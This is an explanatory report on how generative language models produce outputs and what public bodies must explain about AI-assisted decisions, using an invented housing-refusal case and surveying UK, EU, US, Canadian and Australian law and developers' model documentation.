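# Transparency and explainability of generative AI models in the public sector

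## How does a generative model produce an output, and what would explaining it mean?

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Public bodies can use them to summarise files, answer enquiries and draft letters. People have long expected officials to be open about how they work and to be able to explain their decisions. For AI, these expectations are called transparency and explainability. Both are harder to satisfy for a large generative model than for an ordinary program, whose rules were each written by a person, and the difficulty starts with how the model produces its output.

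In an invented case, a claimant applies to her local council for housing support. Her sixty-page file contains an application form, bank statements, a tenancy agreement, notes by council staff and a letter from a hospital. A caseworker loads the file into a language model and asks for a one-page summary. After reading the summary, the caseworker decides to refuse support and has the model draft the refusal letter. The draft's stated ground for refusal is that the claimant missed two appointments without good reason. The summary omits the hospital letter, which shows that she was a patient there on one of the two dates. The caseworker changes one sentence of the draft and sends it. The company that made the model is its developer, and the council, which uses it, is its deployer.

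### One run, step by step

A run is one execution of a model on one input, including its settings and any random choices. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that, in a run, takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond closely to words. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. The system then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents some of the token's meaning. According to *AI Insights*, the UK government's guidance on generative AI, it also attaches a code for the token's position to preserve the word order.

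These lists of numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of simple calculating units called neurons because they are loosely modelled on brain cells. The strengths of the connections between neurons are the model's weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters. The numbers that the neurons compute are called activations. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a new request changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. The model therefore drafts the refusal letter with the same weights as every other letter that day, but computes new activations for each one.

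Almost all current language models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. Its characteristic step is attention, in which a layer computes, for each token, how much every token before it should count. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the formula:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights to produce three tables, Q, K and V, each with one row per token. Comparing a row of Q with the rows of K gives a score for each pair of tokens, and scaling the scores using d, the length of those rows, keeps them within a reasonable range. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The result for each token is an average of the rows of V, weighted by those shares. In the housing file, this is how the numbers for "she" in a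 staff note can carry information from the claimant's name three lines earlier.

After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the token after "So long and thanks for" has a probability of 0.44 of being "all", 0.33 of being "the", 0.15 of being "your" and 0.08 of being "that". To choose a token, the software can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

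A setting called the temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If s(w) is the score of token w, then in the notation of the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, the probability at temperature T is in essence

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. If the textbook's four words were the whole vocabulary, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58 and cut "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. A temperature of 2 would bring them closer together, to 0.35 and 0.15. Low temperatures tend to produce repetitive text and high ones incoherent text. In *Text Generation*, Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) generated a sample at a temperature of 3 that begins with a professor on the telephone and stops making sense by the second sentence. Many systems therefore also exclude the least probable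 tokens. In nucleus sampling, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share of the total, and draws only from those. With a share of 0.9, "that" would drop out of the example, because the other three words already cover 0.92.

The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. After "all" is added, the textbook's probabilities for the next word are 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your". A one-page letter takes several hundred rounds, and each depends on what the earlier ones produced. Once the draft contains the words "because you missed", the next words will almost certainly name something the claimant missed. A different draw a few tokens earlier might have led to a different sentence, so two runs on the same file can produce different letters.

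Many recent models generate a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning in words, before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, compares models with and without this step on a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. The model without it answered "sugar cube", while the reasoning model generated a chain that went through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it answered correctly. A model generates its chain of thought token by token, in the same loop as the answer, and the chain becomes part of the input for the text that follows.

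Most image generators use a different method, called diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to pictures and adjust a network until it can estimate the noise well enough to remove it. To make a new picture, the system starts from a grid of pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often tens of times, while a numerical encoding of the prompt steers each step. Every step revises the whole picture, so there is no sequence of word choices to follow, and the randomness comes mainly from the starting noise. An explanation of an image therefore has to refer to regions and visual features, rather than to words as it would for a letter. Some image generators, however, do produce pictures token by token. *AI Insights* describes the process as largely the same for all media, but this is true only in the general sense that all these systems rely on learned patterns and probabilities.

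### What shapes a run from outside

Most of what determines the letter was in place before the caseworker typed anything. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust its weights whenever the prediction is off. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns grammar and facts this way, but also associations. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model that has often seen "he" after "The professor said that" may come to link professors with men. Nobody wrote that link into the program, and nobody at the council could find it by reading the instructions. A model could learn to link missed appointments with unreliability in the same way.

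Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises outputs according to human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics, whether the answer is correct. The polite and confident tone of the refusal letter probably comes more from this stage than from anything in the claimant's file.

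The finished model goes into a larger system, which the council and its suppliers can configure. Most assistants have a system prompt, an instruction that defines the model's task and tone and that Jurafsky and Martin describe as "silently prepended to any user text". The council's prompt might tell the model to write briefly, cite council policy and avoid medical detail. That last instruction could by itself account for the missing hospital letter. The system may also use retrieval, which fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Here it might fetch the current version of the council's housing policy or an outdated one. Filters may block some inputs and outputs. The request and reply that the caseworker sees on the screen are therefore only part of the text that the model processed.

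### Why the process is hard to see into

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* is the best-known account of why learned systems are hard to understand. It separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, which companies and states use to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming their systems. The second is a lack of technical literacy, because most people cannot read code and would learn little from full disclosure. The third is the scale of the learned system. A program fitted to large amounts of data need not work in steps that match human reasoning, so even a specialist with complete access may be unable to say why it gave a certain result. Burrell's examples were spam filters and handwritten digit recognition, which are tiny systems by present standards.

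All of this applies to the council, which probably reaches the model through an API, a connection over which its software sends and receives text. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, notes that an organisation in this position has no access to the model's internal representations. The caseworker also has no training in machine learning. Suppose, though, that the developer published everything and the council hired an expert to study it. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters, fitted to more than 15 trillion tokens. The expert could look up the value of every parameter but would find no rule about missed appointments among them.

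Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this to training, in which people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They add that a single neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer, so there is no simple index of what each part does. Burrell's distinction is useful in practice because disclosure can remove secrecy, and teaching or plainer writing can make up for a lack of technical literacy, but neither does much about scale.

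### What the words mean

Transparency means giving the right people appropriate information about an AI system, such as what it is, how developers made it and when an office uses it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, likewise ties the information to the recipient's role and knowledge. A note on the refusal letter that an AI model helped draft it would provide transparency in this sense but would not explain the refusal.

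The literature does not agree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. NIST uses explainability for "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability for the meaning of an output in the context of the system's purpose. Atakishiyev and colleagues report a tradition that nearly reverses these meanings, in which interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand a model's inner workings directly, and explainability relies on additional methods to say why a complex model produced a particular output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarizes a Chinese framework that places internal structure, reasoning logic and output results together under explainability and predictability. Two officials who ask for an "explainable" model may therefore want different things.

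Explainability is most simply defined as the ability to say how a system arrived at a given output or decision. The council's system would be explainable, to that extent, if someone could show which entries in the file led to the words "without good reason". Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand the model's internal workings. A researcher would make the model more interpretable by finding the activations that represent a missed appointment and following their effect through the layers.

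In practice, the distinction between methodology explanations and output explanations matters more than either of these words. A methodology explanation describes how a model was built and how it works in general, so it is the same for every output. For example, "The model is a transformer that its developer trained on web text and then tuned on human ratings" applies equally to a letter granting support and a letter refusing it. An output explanation gives the reason the model produced a particular output for a particular input. An example, if true, would be "The draft cites missed appointments because of a staff note on page 41, and without that note it would have cited something else."

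It is less clear what an explanation has to cover for a generative model than for older systems. A program that sorts applications into "grant" and "refuse" has two possible outputs, so explaining one means saying why the program did not produce the other. A letter could have differed in many ways. Someone who asks why the model wrote it may have in mind the ground for refusal, the omission of the hospital stay or the cold tone of the second paragraph, and each could have a different cause. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), a paper on one explanation technique, defines explainability for generative models as understanding how specific inputs, such as words in a prompt, influence the output. This definition is workable but narrow because, as Barez and colleagues observe, methods of this type identify which inputs matter but leave out the computation that connects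 them to the output.

An explanation can also be good in two ways, and it can have one quality without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. If the note on page 41 did tip the draft towards missed appointments, an explanation that cites the note is faithful in that respect, even if it is badly worded. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. A fluent paragraph about the claimant's savings might satisfy the caseworker even if the bank statements made no difference to the draft.

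Generative models are very good at producing plausible text, including justifications for their own answers. The model that answered "sugar cube" to the riddle justified its answer line by line, saying that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* describes the same problem with risk summaries in policing, where an officer who reads the model's justification cannot tell whether it gives the real basis of the assessment or only the most plausible-sounding story. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers in their own field often validate methods by whether they seem intuitively plausible instead of testing them rigorously.

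### Who would ask what

The right explanation also depends on who is asking. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, distinguish end users, who work with a model directly, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but never use it. Their example is a physician who uses a model to help take clinical notes, and the patient the notes describe. Similarly, a caseworker who uses a model is an end user, and the claimant is an indirect stakeholder.

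In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. The groups largely agreed on what transparency should achieve, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of the end users felt current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The survey did not separately group people in the claimant's position, who get less from a system's notices and help pages than its users do.

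The claimant would first want to know whether a machine had any part in the refusal. She would also want to know which facts counted against her, whether the decision took account of the hospital letter, whether keeping one of the two appointments would have changed the outcome, and whom she can ask to review the case.

The caseworker's questions come before the letter goes out. Has the summary left out something that matters? Does the phrase "without good reason" come from the file, the council's policy or neither? If she asks the model why it wrote the phrase, can she believe the reply?

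A court would be more interested in the council's decision than in the model itself. Public authorities often have a legal duty to give reasons, so the court would ask what the council's reasons were and whether the caseworker had reached them herself or merely adopted them from the draft. It would also ask what she had read before she signed, whether she had considered the hospital letter, and what record exists of the instructions and documents used to generate the draft.

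An auditor would want to look beyond the one letter and check how often the summaries omit medical evidence, and whether this happens more to disabled claimants than to others. The auditor would also want to know which version of the model was in use that day, at what temperature and with which system prompt, who had last changed that prompt, and whether the council would get the same letter if it ran the same file again.

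## What must a public body be able to explain, and to whom?

The claimant, the court and the auditor have different questions for the council and different powers to act on a poor answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A council that publishes a long description of its AI system has supplied information, but by this definition it is not accountable until somebody can question the description and impose consequences for a bad answer.

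A public body that uses a generative model is accountable to at least five parties. The affected person can complain or ask for a review. A court can quash the decision. An auditor can examine hundreds of files and publicly criticise a pattern that no single claimant could see. A legislature, or the elected members of a council, can summon officials, cut a budget or change the rules. The public can use freedom-of-information requests, the press and the vote.

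The council is the actor in all these relationships. The claimant has no contract with the developer, and the council cannot tell her what the developer withholds from it. Partly for this reason, the UK Government's guidance for public servants, the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025), suggests writing transparency requirements into contracts with suppliers.

Bovens's definition includes both explaining and justifying, and with a generative model a public body can do one without the other. Explaining the refusal letter means saying what caused its words to appear, while justifying the refusal means showing that the facts and the law support it. Even a perfect account of why the model produced "without good reason" would not show that the refusal was justified. A lawyer could also write a sound justification afterwards without explaining why the model drafted the letter as it did.

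### Reasons for any decision

The oldest legal duty to explain is the duty to give reasons for a decision, which applies to many public authorities whether or not the official used a language model. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts add one where fairness requires it. For example, when someone applies to a council in England as homeless, section 184 of the Housing Act 1996 requires the council to tell them its reasons on any issue it decides against them.

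The usual English test of adequate reasons comes from a planning case, *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004). Reasons can be short, but they must be intelligible and enable the reader to understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the main points in dispute. The council's letter would probably fail, because "without good reason" is a conclusion. An adequate letter would say which appointments she missed, what explanation the council had for each, and why it was not good enough. Writing this out would also make the writer notice the problem with rejecting her hospital stay as a reason.

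The timing of an explanation also matters. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), another homelessness case, the council's letter gave one reason for its decision, and an officer later told the court that the real reasons were different. The Court of Appeal refused to let the new reasons replace the old ones. A council that sends a letter written by a generative model therefore cannot count on working out its reasons after somebody sues.

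US federal agencies face a similar requirement. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. The Supreme Court said in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Courts judge the action on the grounds the agency gave at the time, a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). An agency that denies a written application must usually also give a brief statement of its grounds.

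In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court drew a distinction close to the one between plausible and faithful explanations. The government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights. The Court found this reason contrived and sent the matter back, because the law requires agencies to give their genuine reasons. A language model can produce well-formed reasons for any outcome, whether or not an official held them. But American courts rarely inquire into what officials were thinking, so they would often accept a plausible generated reason.

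These duties all concern individual decisions, and none requires an explanation of how a model works or why it produced a given sentence. An official who read the whole file and reached her own view could satisfy them without knowing anything about transformers. Satisfying them becomes difficult when the only reasons available are those in the model's draft.

### Rules for decisions taken without a person

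Data protection law adds rights over automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A public body will normally need the last of these, and the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

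Scholars long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of one's own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, and that people could expect only general information about how a system works. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it did include an explanation of one's own case.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her uncreditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and gave her a score that showed very good credit standing. The information was easy to understand, but it did not match the profiling behind the refusal. An expert for the Vienna court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value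 assigned to her on each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check her own.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The Court added that the complexity of the operations does not excuse anyone from explaining them. It suggested that for a profile like this one, it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

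Article 15(1)(h) therefore covers both method and output, and the words "actually applied" make the explanation's faithfulness part of the legal test. The Court's suggested solution suits a credit score, because someone can recalculate that single number with a different income, but it is less obvious what counts as a "different result" when the output is a letter.

The ruling also limits secrecy. If an organisation thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court found that a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, was incompatible with the GDPR. A council in the EU could not refuse an explanation merely by saying that its supplier's model is confidential.

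Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such decisions are generally allowed, but those based on health data and other sensitive categories need explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Public Law Project, a campaigning charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. The Playbook predates the change, so its statement that Article 22 prohibits these decisions is out of date.

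In place of the old prohibition, the organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions it has taken about them, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) that people must be given "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", and that repeating a privacy notice is not enough. Other articles of the UK GDPR still require the organisation to provide information about the system's logic when it collects data and when someone asks for their own data. UK law therefore requires both a methodology explanation and an output explanation, but at different times.

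The draft guidance fits older systems better than generative ones. It recommends systems that can produce an audit trail of "key decision points", and it expects organisations to understand why the system did not prefer any alternatives it considered. A lending system may have such points, but a model that chooses several hundred tokens has too many, and none of them is the point at which the refusal was decided. The guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, the Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, and on 13 November the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

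### Rules that include assisted decisions

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if the decision is not fully automated. The system must be listed in the Act's Annex III, which for this purpose excludes critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer how it used the system in reaching the decision and what "the main elements of the decision" were. The deployer must therefore explain the individual case, but the text does not clearly require it to explain why the model produced its output.

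Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, and the Act's recitals mention housing assistance. Under Article 25, a council that uses a general-purpose chatbot for such assessments can turn it into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

The safer date to give for when Article 86 starts to bind is 2 December 2027, although on a literal reading it already does. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the package left the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. The Commission's proposal, as reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which do not include Article 86. But the postponed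 sections contain the provisions that define a high-risk system, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the systems in Annex III. Anyone who relied on Article 86 before then would be relying on a classification that does not yet apply.

Some claimants may wait even longer. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which the law firm Kennedys wrote before the amendments passed, says that high-risk systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Under Article 111 of the Act, this deadline covers systems already in use when the new rules start to apply.

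Canada went further, and earlier, with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019. The directive binds federal departments and defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Departments must give clients a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached a decision. The detail required depends on an impact assessment of the system. For a refusal at the higher impact levels, departments must explain the system's role, the data, the output and the main factors behind the decision, so the directive covers both method and output. Its weakness is enforcement, because it is an internal government policy and not a statute under which a client can sue.

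### When the model only drafts or summarises

Most of these rules were written with scoring and eligibility systems in mind. In the housing case, the model only drafted the letter, and a person signed it. The table shows what would happen if each rule applied to the council.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the body must explain | The letter the model drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons (England, US federal agencies) | A type of decision for which the law requires reasons | The decision | Covered, whatever tools the official used |
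| GDPR Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Method and output | Covered if the caseworker's part was nominal |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D, with the information rights | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Method and output, at different times | Covered if the caseworker's part was nominal |
| AI Act Article 86 | A significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably covered, unless the system's task counts as preparatory |
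| Canada's directive | A system that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision | Method and output | Covered, on the wording |

A human signature does not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The caseworker drew strongly on the draft letter, changing only one sentence. But *SCHUFA* concerned a number predicting whether someone would pay, and it is uncertain how far the reasoning extends to prose. The draft letter is easier to call a decision than a neutral summary would be, because it contained a judgement of the claimant's conduct and a proposed outcome.

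UK guidance is more specific. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person who is meaningfully involved should be able to change the outcome, understand the system's limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. They must be involved before the decision takes effect, and occasional spot checks are not enough. One of the ICO's examples is an HR manager who reviews data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. The caseworker's involvement looks weak on these criteria because, although she had the same authority as the manager, she reviewed a summary of the file rather than the data itself.

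If it was not meaningful, the council might have had no power to decide in this way at all, which is a bigger problem than a missing explanation. The file contained a hospital letter, which is health data, so the stricter conditions for sensitive data might apply. The council could reply, awkwardly, that the decision was not based on the letter because the summary left it out.

Public bodies may also misjudge whether their tools support decisions or make them. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the regulator found this problem in recruitment, where many employers described their tools as decision support but there was often no meaningful human involvement. This suggests that an organisation's own label is poor evidence of how much people are involved in its decisions. Because the finding concerns employers rather than councils, it does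 not show how often officials merely sign what a model gives them.

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The recitals mention file handling and the translation of documents. Summarising a file also seems to count as preparation, unlike proposing a ground for refusal. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which includes evaluating their reliability or behaviour.

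Focusing on the final step overlooks how summaries can affect a decision. A caseworker can disagree with a proposed refusal, but she cannot give weight to a letter that the summary left out and she never saw. The summary may well have influenced the outcome more than the draft did, although it looks less like a decision. Canada's wording deals with this better than any test of how involved the human was, because it includes technology that assists judgement.

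The council has duties even where the automated-decision rules do not apply. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from a London public-sector innovation body and a law firm, points out that wider data protection law and public-sector rules often still require transparency and human review. English administrative law also has a duty to inquire, which comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976. The Education Secretary had ordered a council to reorganise its schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for its grammar schools in time. The House of Lords found that he had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether it could.

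Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty extends to AI systems that influence a decision. An authority that relies heavily on a system would have to inquire into its suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The argument is attractive because it covers summaries as easily as scores. The council, for example, would have to ask how often its summaries omit medical evidence before relying on them. But the courts intervene only where no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once an official relies on that system. For now, this is an argument in a legal blog post and not a ruling.

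### Australia's version of the problem

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt. The tax office later said it had made no such decision. A majority of the Full Federal Court agreed because, in its view, a decision requires somebody to go through a mental process of reaching a conclusion. The dissenting judge thought the law should adapt to the way agencies now work. The majority's view creates a problem when agencies use generative AI, because the less thought an official gives to a letter, the weaker the case that there is a decision to challenge or give reasons for. Yet Australian federal law can require a full statement of reasons, with findings on the material facts and the evidence behind them.

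The wider debate follows Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly raised welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights. In 2023, the Royal Commission on the scheme recommended that the government reform the law on automated decisions, publish plain-language explanations of how it uses them, and open the underlying rules to expert scrutiny. The government has since moved to regulate the area, led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act also require privacy policies to describe the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially and directly contribute to. This duty can therefore cover some assisted decisions, but because it concerns only kinds of decisions, it does not require an explanation of why a particular person's application failed.

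Robodebt's method was simple, and its critics could show exactly what was wrong with it. Generative AI brings other problems. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) notes that language models have greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, which people need when an agency explains itself poorly. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews federal decisions, now has a practice direction on generative AI in its proceedings. *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reports the tribunal's warning that lawyers who breach their professional obligations may face regulatory action. An opinion article in The Point, *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026), blames governments and argues that AI need not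 be superintelligent to provide cover for secretive and poor decisions.

### How UK guidance sorts explanations

Statutes say when a body must explain itself, but seldom how to put an explanation together. Two British classifications try to help. The UK Government's Playbook distinguishes five kinds of transparency:

- Technical transparency concerns the system's code, algorithms and training data.
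- Process transparency concerns how people designed, deployed and checked the system.
- Outcome-based transparency means being able to tell those affected how the system works and which factors influence its outputs, with explanations of individual decisions on request.
- Internal transparency means keeping records within the organisation, including prompts and outputs.
- Public transparency means telling people at large where the organisation uses AI, for example in a register.

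The list is a useful checklist, but its categories are inconsistent. Internal and public transparency are defined by who receives the information, while the other three are defined by what it contains. Outcome-based transparency also combines explaining the methodology with explaining the output, so a department could describe how its system generally works and believe it had covered outcomes.

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drew a clearer distinction in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020). A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind a particular result in everyday language and, where a person took part, says how that person used the output. A process-based explanation differs slightly from a methodology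 explanation because it need not describe how the model works. An example is "We tested the summaries for missing medical evidence in March, and the head of housing approved the tool."

Practice has changed considerably since the ICO published *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the technical chapter of this guidance. The chapter distinguishes local explanations, which cover single results, from global ones, which cover a model's behaviour as a whole. It also recommends that organisations processing social or demographic data prefer interpretable models and avoid "black box" systems, which include neural networks. Large language models are neural networks, and a housing file contains a lot of social data. Followed literally, the guidance would lead the council to avoid the tool, or at least to use a simpler one for anything that affects the outcome.

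An organisation that uses a black box anyway should add tools that approximate its logic, and it should warn officials and the people affected that these tools explain the system only partly. The chapter also tells buyers to ask vendors for the information they need about a system. If a council reaches its model through an API, the technical part of any explanation depends on what the vendor discloses.

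## What do developers disclose about how their models work?

A few developers publish nearly everything about how their models work, and some publish almost nothing. The best-known companies mostly publish long reports on how they tested a model but very little about what they used to build it.

### What a full account would contain

A complete methodology explanation would describe the model's architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers) and give its number of parameters. It would list the sources, amounts and languages of the training data and describe what the developers filtered out. It would also describe what the developers rewarded at each training stage. Finally, it would include the amount of computation, the evaluation results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, the model's known weaknesses, and the changes between versions.

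Some details of a model's training would help a council anticipate its errors. If most of the legal text in the training data is American, the model may be unreliable on English homelessness law. If human raters preferred short, confident summaries, the model may be more likely to leave out a hospital letter that complicates the case. Evaluation results are harder to use, because a model may have seen the test questions in training, which inflates its score. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions.

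Version changes matter most to an auditor who wants to rerun an old file, because developers replace models without changing the product name. Developers may also serve a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and test results for the original may not hold for the copy. The figure for training computation is mainly for regulators. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

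### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every model should come with a model card, a short document on its intended uses, performance and limits. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for older and younger men and women. The idea suited models with one task and a measurable error rate, but uptake was still patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis that found cards for only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

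Major developers now publish a much longer document with each important model. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs a system card, because it also covers the safeguards around the model, while Google has kept the older name, model card. These public documents can run to more than a hundred pages. They mostly report tests for dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour by the model and resistance to misuse. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents them as trading cards, which readers can compare to find gaps in the reporting.

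Over time, developers have published longer evaluations but shorter descriptions of their training data. According to *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), by the think tank Open Future, OpenAI published the exact composition of the training data for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 for describing training data only very briefly. Readers can therefore learn more from a system card about what a model might do than about how its developer made it.

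### What EU law requires

The AI Act calls large generative models general-purpose AI models and their developers providers. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about their models to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary.

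The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to meet the first two. The code is voluntary, and xAI, for example, did not sign its transparency chapter. Signatories fill in the *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each entry for one or more recipients: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, and "downstream providers" (companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems). The public summary follows a separate, compulsory template in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The table combines the two documents.

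| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | About 20 words | About 20 words | About 20 words | No |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Broad range | Broad range | No |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No | One of three broad ranges |
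| How the provider selected data and looked for bias | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cleaning and filtering | General description | General description | General description | Only copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |
| Evaluation results and known weaknesses | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |

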